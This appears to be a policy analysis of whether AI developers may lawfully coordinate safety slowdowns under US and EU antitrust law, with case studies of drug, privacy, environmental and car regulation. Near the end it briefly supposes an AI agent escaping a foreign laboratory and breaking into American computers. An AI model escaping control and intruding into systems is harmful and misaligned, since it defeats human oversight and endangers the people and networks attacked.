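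Restricting output is on the list because it can raise prices as surely as fixing them. If oil companies agree to pump less, the price goes up even if they never discuss it. An agreement to release AI models later looks similar, since customers have to wait for a better product and keep paying for the old one.

A cap on research computing resembles an output restriction less closely than a joint delay of a finished product does. Companies can use the spare chips to serve customers, so they may sell more AI this year and even charge less for it, while the cap restricts next year's models. A court could still condemn the cap, because developers compete largely by improving their models, but the companies would have a better case for being judged under the rule of reason.

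Breaking Section 1 can be a crime, although prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for price fixing and similar schemes. Injured customers can sue for three times their losses, and each company in a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. If five developers cost their customers $1 billion, any one of them might have to pay $3 billion. Customers would struggle to prove how much they would have gained from a model that didn't yet exist. But Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court is enough to deter a company, even one that would win.

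A company that slows down alone is safe, because Section 1 requires an agreement. Anthropic's six-week training delay and its decision to admit outside evaluators are therefore safe. Publicly inviting competitors to slow down too is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only competitor how they could end a price war. Asking the government to slow everyone down is much safer, because American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that limit competition.

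### The engineers' safety defence

Developers would naturally reply that they were slowing down for safety, a defence similar to one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

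The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry which thinks competition too dangerous must make that argument to Congress. It therefore didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. The ruling is awkward for AI developers, because the usual argument for coordination is that competition makes companies cut safety work.

The AI developers' case differs from the engineers' in some ways. Felstead points out that the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test than toward the engineers' ban, which applied to every project, however simple. Developers could also argue that safety benefits competition itself, for example by showing that customers buy more AI when they trust it. That argument works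 better for a test of whether a model leaks customers' data than for a test of whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an anonymous antitrust expert warns against asking regulators to weigh safety against lost competition at all. The engineers' case arguably forbids it, and officials who accepted one social goal as an excuse for limiting competition might have to accept many others. This is a strong reason to leave the decision to a legislature, though doing so doesn't help a company that discovers a dangerous capability before the legislature has acted.

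### From shared warnings to speed limits

Most safety cooperation carries much less legal risk than a pause. The ratings below are rough because courts have hardly ruled on any of these kinds of agreements between AI developers.

| Agreement | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share data about attacks and security flaws | Low | Adding prices, customers or product plans |
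| Research safety together | Low | Restricting what members research by themselves |
| Use common safety tests | Low to moderate | Designing tests that competitors can't pass |
| Set common thresholds for release | Moderate to high | Promising to withhold any model that fails |
| Limit computing power or the pace of research | High | Penalising members that go faster |

Companies can use common tests to keep out a competitor. In the 1980s, American manufacturers of steel conduit, the tubes that protect electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited new members to the association that wrote the code, paid for them to attend the meeting and narrowly won the vote. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturers were not immune from an antitrust claim. They had argued that plastic conduit gave off toxic fumes in a fire, which shows how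 hard it can be to separate a safety argument from a commercial one.

Release thresholds can be fairly safe legally if each company decides alone what to do with the test results. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a stricter scheme, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. Felstead considers several versions of this scheme. Voluntary pauses raise little concern, while a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. The scheme is easier to defend if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test still delays another company's product.

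Felstead also points out that commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold but give a plaintiff proof that an agreement exists.

Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview through a consortium called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in critical infrastructure. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 because members share sensitive information and get exclusive access to the model. The analysis also said that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access.

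This case seems weaker than one against a joint slowdown. A company may usually choose its own customers, and Anthropic had a plausible reason to give defenders a head start. The case would be stronger if members that compete with one another voted on whom to admit, or if the consortium kept a security company out long after the danger had passed.

### What existing protections leave out

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law on joint research, requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. If ventures notify the government and later lose in court, they pay actual damages instead of triple. These protections suit a joint laboratory for alignment research. But the Act excludes most agreements that restrict how members sell their own products or what other research they do, and a pacing agreement largely fits that description.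 The Act also protects organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, their statement covers information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. A warning that someone is using thousands of fake accounts to distill a model fits this description fairly well, but plans for a launch or a training budget don't. The statement doesn't prevent states or private plaintiffs from suing, though a court may find it persuasive.

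Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the Justice Department is considering updating antitrust rules for AI. The Biden administration withdrew broader guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central reports that the agencies took comments on a replacement until May 2026. One submission proposed a threshold of 25 per cent of the market for research partnerships. If companies with a larger combined share got no protection, the threshold would probably exclude a partnership between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose cooperation matters most.

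Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Several experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted like this option because it requires no new law. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies. A letter that took six months would be no use to companies deciding whether to stop a training run this week. Even a prompt letter wouldn't bind states or private plaintiffs.

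Felstead considers a binding law the cleanest solution. If Congress orders every developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that stops is obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Encouragement from officials isn't enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices by buying surplus fuel, and said that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of the scheme could not have made it legal. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September is voluntary, so it would offer little protection if they later agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

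### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a statutory waiver on 23 July 2026. They present it as a way to protect American models from Chinese theft and distillation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The supporters quoted there include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

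The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. One lets companies share information and help each other with serious AI risks, including weapons, loss of control and theft by countries such as China. The other, which the press release barely mentions, lets them agree to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI. Before doing so, they must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

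The companies don't need approval to begin, but if somebody sues, they must prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The bill's explicit warning that it doesn't permit price fixing, market division or boycotts applies only to exchanges of information. For agreements to delay AI, the main safeguard is the requirement that the companies act for security. A price-fixing scheme would plainly fail that test, but a boycott that the members sincerely believed would improve safety might not.

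The notices stay secret, so a smaller competitor might not learn of an agreement that affected it. The bill also has no expiry date and doesn't require members to admit other developers.

An earlier version, Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), would also have required notice to the FTC and let either agency seek an injunction against unreasonably anticompetitive acts. The Senate amendment in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July dropped the notice to the FTC. Both earlier versions exempted exchanges of information to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill exempts the agreement itself.

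Under the July bill, the Attorney General can still get a court to block a sincere agreement by showing, with evidence, that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. Those risks include China developing AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. An Attorney General who shared Bessent's fears could therefore argue for blocking a slowdown because it would let China get ahead.

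The sponsors tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate did not vote on the amendment proposed in July. In September, Asianet Newsable cited a Bloomberg report that the legislation had been added to the defence bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Neither report establishes that the final bill included the exemption. The separate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

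### A waiver wouldn't bind Brussels

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can apply Article 101 to companies based outside the EU if their agreement affects the European market, and can fine them up to 10 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover.

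In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies had held back a technology that would have benefited the public, though they hadn't fixed prices. AI developers could argue that their agreement, by contrast, held back a technology to protect people. They would then have to prove that the agreement promoted progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposed no unnecessary restrictions and left enough competition.

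American companies could leave European launches out of an agreement to delay releases. But an agreement to slow research would delay models everywhere, including Europe, so the companies would need some assurance from EU regulators as well as a waiver from the US government.

### Conversations or limits

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by The Indian Express. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. He is probably right about those talks, which Asianet Newsable describes as focused on cooperation rather than on slowing development. But Amodei's plan also includes limits on progress, which need much more legal protection than conversations do. Holland & Knight quotes a footnote where he suggests "government mediation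 or waivers of antitrust restrictions" for the legally difficult parts.

Companies may have asked for more than Amodei's wording suggests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that no frontier developer had asked his office for a meeting.

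FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that a request for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time greatly alarmed him. He suspects that the large developers want barriers to protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

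Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division in the same administration, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on security. That is a good answer to someone who wants to share threat data, but not to the argument that a company may cut safety work because it expects its competitors to do the same.

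It is reasonable to fear that agreements between AI developers would protect incumbents. If every developer agreed to grow by the same percentage, a challenger a tenth of OpenAI's size would stay a tenth of its size. Expensive common tests would also cost Cohere a larger share of its revenue than Google. Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI adds to the concern, because Microsoft also sells its own models. A cap set as a fixed amount of computing power would be fairer to challengers, because only the largest developers would reach it.

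### Would a waiver help a rival nation?

A waiver could make the American lead larger or smaller, depending on what companies did with it. They could make their models harder to copy by sharing warnings about distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together on this in April, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), but legal certainty might let them share more, and sooner. An agreement to slow research could shrink the lead, because it wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

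Weaker competition could also slow progress for reasons unrelated to safety. Companies might keep a limit on development speed after the danger had passed because it saved them money, or use shared rules to shut out a start-up with a better method. Under the earlier assumptions, with half of China's progress dependent on American work, a cap that halves research computing shortens the American lead by about 1.75 months a year. Keeping the cap for two unnecessary years would shorten a seven-month lead by half, or 3.5 months.

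Foreign competition would limit some abuses. For example, if American developers charged $10 for a service that costs them $6 to supply, and used a joint delay to raise the price to $12, their profit per customer would rise from $4 to $6. They would gain only if they kept more than two-thirds of their customers, and cheap Chinese models make that harder. But the customers who leave may well switch to Chinese models, so this limit would not do much to reassure someone worried about China.

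Government supervision would reduce the risk if officials had to approve each agreement and could end it. The Defense Production Act already provides similar supervision for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive agreement wouldn't achieve the same purpose, officials attend the meetings, and agreements expire after five years unless renewed. Officials have used this power to secure supplies, including medical goods in the pandemic and nuclear fuel since 2025, so it would be hard to justify using it to slow an industry down. But Congress could include the same safeguards in a law covering agreements between AI developers.

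Five years would be too long for an AI agreement. A bad decision would do less damage if the agreement expired after six months unless its members showed that the danger remained and that China wasn't about to catch up. The government would also need its own evidence, because otherwise most of the case for renewal would come from the companies that benefit from the agreement.

Open membership would protect challengers if any developer could join by accepting the same limits, without the existing members' consent. But a group that shares warnings about Chinese distillation can't reasonably send them to the companies it suspects, and a group that tests unreleased models needs strict security. Congress could therefore let every developer help make the rules, but limit access to sensitive data to those that meet a published security standard. It could also bar members from punishing cloud companies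 or customers for dealing with outsiders, so that a developer that didn't join would lose only the benefits of membership.

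## What other regulated industries show about losing ground abroad

Governments have often regulated an industry before their trading partners did, and economists have measured some of the results. Countries lost ground in some cases but not in others, depending mainly on whether the rule covered foreign sellers, whether companies could move the regulated activity abroad, how much even a small company had to spend to comply, and how large the market was.

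### Drug approval in the United States

In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective, as well as safe, before selling it. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over clinical trials and removed the deadline for the agency's decisions. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

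Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the new law. His model, based on data from 1948–62, predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year for the period after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the law. He estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drugs, without counting any effect on safety.

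Peltzman's model left out the supply of scientific ideas, so if chemists had already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, he would have blamed the law for the resulting drop in new drugs. Others thought that thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had made companies and doctors more cautious, or that better science had made testing more expensive. The FDA at first argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed.

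*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain to separate these explanations. British companies worked with the same science and had the same fear of another thalidomide, but Britain didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research spending per new drug rose from $4.3 million to $25.6 million in the United States, in 1963 dollars, and from $2.5 million to $6.9 million in Britain. If American costs had risen only as fast as British ones, spending per new drug would have reached about $12 million, roughly half the actual figure.

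Their more detailed analysis estimated that the law multiplied the cost per drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. They probably underestimated the effect, because they treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, even though Britain had introduced some safety reviews and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. After Britain tightened its own law in 1971, its research productivity fell faster than America's. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since it was only one more change in one country.

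American patients fell furthest behind. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 13 per cent more new drugs than Britain, but in 1966–71 it introduced only about half as many as Britain did. American companies increasingly launched their own discoveries in Britain first, and by the 1970s they were doing more of their research abroad. Smaller American companies dropped out of drug discovery because few could afford the trials.

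Foreign companies didn't gain an advantage in the American market, however, because the FDA applied the same requirements to them. The American industry also kept its position in the long run. The United States remained the most profitable place to sell a new drug, so companies had good reason to pay for the required trials. If a small country had imposed the same requirements alone, many companies might have stopped selling there.

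Much of the delay came from the way the FDA ran its reviews. Its average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for committing to review deadlines. Abiri reports that the median review time has since fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9. Faster routes for some drugs also contributed, but the improvement suggests that a government can keep a demanding standard and still cut the wait if it pays for enough staff.

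### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see and delete the data held about them. It covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is based. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules up to 4 per cent of their worldwide sales.

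In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU with investment elsewhere before and after the law. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States. The fall was about 31 per cent for companies that relied heavily on data, and 30.3 per cent for those less than three years old. The fall was largest in the first six months.

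The timing makes the law a plausible cause, since deals fell much less after the EU adopted it in 2016 than after it took effect. But a comparison like this can exaggerate the European loss. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap grows by two. This may well have happened, because Jia, Jin and colleagues found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors shifted towards companies closer to home.

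The GDPR held European and foreign companies to the same rules, but it hurt European ones more, probably because start-ups usually begin in their home market. A new company in Berlin had to comply from its first European customer, while one in Boston could grow in America and deal with the GDPR later.

The law's effect on apps is more disputed. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps that were in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2 per cent. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent. Apps also became less intrusive, although that trend had begun earlier.

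Two researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The decline began in late March, before the law applied, and Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters. Less than 18 per cent of Google Play's revenue came from Europe, so a European law alone is unlikely to have made a third of the world's apps unprofitable.

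The Oxford criticism casts doubt on the figure of a third, but the law probably did remove some apps. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already gone out of business. Still, losing apps is different from losing ground to a rival nation, because the law reached developers everywhere. That reach also made it hard for Janßen and colleagues to find apps to use as a comparison.

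### Factories that can move

Environmental rules provide better evidence about relocation, because they often apply to domestic factories but not to imported goods. After 1970, American counties with dirty air had to impose stricter limits on polluters than counties with cleaner air. The economist Michael Greenstone found that over 15 years, polluting industries in the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to those in the other counties. A factory that moved from a stricter county to another would count twice in that figure, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. Moving between counties is also usually much easier than moving between countries, because the factory can keep all its customers.

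Some activities do move abroad. In 2008 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air by 90 percent. Companies then sent more used car batteries to Mexico, where recycling plants faced weaker limits. Shinsuke Tanaka and colleagues found that the air near American recycling plants became cleaner, while more babies near the Mexican plants were born underweight. The rule protected Americans partly by moving the harm to Mexico, because it didn't cover recycling there and batteries were cheap to ship.

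The EU's carbon market, which began in 2005, shows that a country can regulate first without losing much industry. Companies must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, but most studies have found little sign that this drove production abroad. The EU gave many free permits to industries exposed to foreign competition, and a steelworks is expensive to move. As the EU withdraws those free permits, it is extending the carbon price to imports of steel, cement and some other goods, starting with 2026 imports. A steelmaker that leaves the EU but still sells there will therefore save less than it used to.

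Strict rules may also benefit the companies they cover. In what became known as the Porter hypothesis, the business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better ways of working, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. The weaker form of the hypothesis is only that rules lead to more innovation of the kind they reward, while the stronger form is that companies end up more profitable.

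There is good evidence for the weaker form, since companies that have to pay for pollution tend to develop cleaner technology. The stronger form is harder to believe in general. Economists who criticised Porter asked why companies would need a regulator to make them do something profitable. They might need one if managers had overlooked the opportunity or if each company was waiting for another to go first, but that won't be the case for every regulation.

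Abiri's favourite examples are Tesla and BYD, which he thinks environmental standards created. California required carmakers to sell some zero-emission cars or buy credits from companies that did. Tesla earned a great deal by selling credits to other carmakers, so the rule helped Tesla at its competitors' expense. BYD is a Chinese company that benefited from Chinese subsidies and rules. Its success should not reassure Americans who worry about China, since a rival may turn out to be better at making what the rules reward.

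### Cars that had to meet the same standard

American safety standards for cars took effect in 1968 and applied to imported cars as well as domestic ones, so a carmaker couldn't avoid them by building its cars in Japan or Germany. The American market was large enough that Toyota and Volkswagen redesigned their cars to sell there.

American carmakers still lost ground. Imports rose from about a tenth of new car sales in 1968 to more than a quarter in 1980. Safety standards are an unlikely explanation, because the imports met them too. Fuel prices had soared, and Japanese companies sold small, reliable cars that used less petrol. The evidence is much weaker than for drugs, since it rests on sales figures without a comparison country. But it suggests that regulation isn't always to blame when a regulated industry declines.

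The fixed cost of meeting the standards mattered more to companies with few American customers. Citroën left the American market in the 1970s, when its height-adjusting suspension made a new bumper standard hard to meet. Some buyers also got around the rules by importing cars built for other countries. They were bringing in tens of thousands a year by the mid-1980s, but Congress made this much harder in 1988.

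Mercedes and its supplier Bosch sold antilock brakes and electronic stability control years before the United States required stability control on new cars. The requirement spread an existing invention to cheaper cars, which was valuable. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* quotes a claim that safety requirements led to inventions such as airbags, antilock brakes and stability control, but this probably gives regulators too much credit.

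The deciding features in the five cases were:

| Rule | Foreign sellers covered? | What the regulating country lost | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval, 1962 | Yes | Earlier access to new drugs, and some research | High cost of trials, offset by a large market |
| EU data protection, 2018 | Yes | Some venture investment | Fixed costs for start-ups in their home market |
| US limit on airborne lead, 2008 | No | Some battery recycling | Recycling could move cheaply |
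| EU carbon market, 2005 | Not at first | Little so far | Free permits, and plants that are costly to move |
| US car safety, 1968 | Yes | Little that the standards can explain | Imports had to comply to reach a large market |

### Bradford's "false choice"

Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, argued in 2024 that the choice between digital regulation and innovation is a false one. In Abiri's summary, Bradford accepts that digital rules have real costs, especially for smaller companies. But she thinks Europe trails America in technology mainly because its capital markets are fragmented, its bankruptcy laws are harsh, its immigration rules keep talent out and its labour laws make companies less flexible. She also thinks that rules against dominant platforms can make innovation more varied by letting new companies enter the market.

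People who blame regulation rely heavily on the studies of venture investment. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) said an early version of the research had confirmed predictions that the GDPR would make European technology firms less competitive. Bradford's explanation doesn't account well for the fall in investment, because Europe's bankruptcy and immigration laws didn't suddenly get worse in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

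But Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before 2018, so a fall that began that year can't explain why Europe was already behind. Europe did have an earlier data protection law, from 1995, but it was much weaker. The GDPR most likely widened a gap that had other causes. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness similarly blamed both regulation and the shortage of capital for growing companies.

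How a government applies its rules also matters. Britain's financial regulator lets some companies test new products under its supervision before they get full approval. Abiri cites research that found companies in this scheme raised 15 per cent more money. This suggests that companies gain from knowing what a regulator wants. It doesn't show that every rule attracts investment, because investors may value the regulator's attention as a sign of quality.

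If Bradford is right about Europe, the United States has less to fear from safety rules than Europe's record suggests, because it would keep its deep capital markets and its appeal to foreign researchers. Her argument helps supporters of pacing much less, because they do have to choose between regulation and speed.

### How AI differs

The loss of young companies after the GDPR is probably the least relevant finding for frontier AI laws, because most of those laws spare start-ups. A law that didn't spare them could repeat Europe's experience, and so could vague rules, since Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest that uncertainty about enforcement helped deter investors.

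A patent stopped competitors from selling copies of a new drug, even if the new drug reached the market late. An AI developer has much less protection against distillation, but if it slows down, the followers that copy it slow down too. When drug companies lost time in 1962, their foreign competitors did not slow down in the same way.

Free downloads also make it harder to apply a standard to imports. Customs officers could eventually stop cars that didn't meet American standards because each car had to arrive at a port, but people can download Kimi K3 without anything passing through customs. The car standards are still a fairly good precedent for AI models that companies sell over the internet. People who download open-weight models would be more like the buyers who imported their own cars, but far more numerous.

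Delays matter more when products change quickly. The FDA's extra 20 months of review equaled about a tenth of the 17-year term of an American patent at the time. The same delay would be almost three times as long as a seven-month lead in AI. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a two-month review that can't run alongside its own testing would take up half that interval. Even so, an industry can recover from such a delay. China's AI industry did after regulators held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months in 2023, according to research that Abiri cites.

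AI business would move to China less easily than battery recycling moved to Mexico. Mexican recyclers could expand when American batteries arrived, but Chinese developers don't have enough chips to serve a large share of America's customers. An American developer that wanted to escape domestic rules would also struggle to move its research to China, because export controls would stop it from taking its best chips there. It could more easily rent chips in a third country. To prevent this, a government could apply its rules to the company wherever it trains its models, or make compliance a condition of exporting the chips.

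The most important difference between AI and these industries is that AI may have military uses. When Europe lost venture deals, it lost income and perhaps some good products, but the loss gave nobody a means of attacking it. If a lead in AI has military value, even a small economic loss could matter a great deal. These studies can help estimate how much ground a country might lose, but they don't measure how dangerous that would be.

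AI research that moves abroad can still harm the country that regulated it. American children near recycling plants breathed cleaner air after the work moved to Mexico. But if dangerous AI research moved abroad, an agent that escaped from a foreign laboratory could break into American computers. This strengthens the case for rules that cover foreign developers and for agreements with their governments, and it weakens the case for a domestic rule that merely sends the same research elsewhere.

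Governments would need to measure these effects much sooner than economists did for drugs. Peltzman published his estimate 11 years after the 1962 law, and Grabowski and colleagues published theirs five years after that. Economists had a first estimate of the GDPR's effect on investment within six months, but the effect was strongest in those months, so the estimate was a poor guide to the later effect. A government that regulates AI could record its country's lead, investment and release dates before a rule takes effect, and check them every few months. It would have to avoid repealing a good rule because of one bad quarter.
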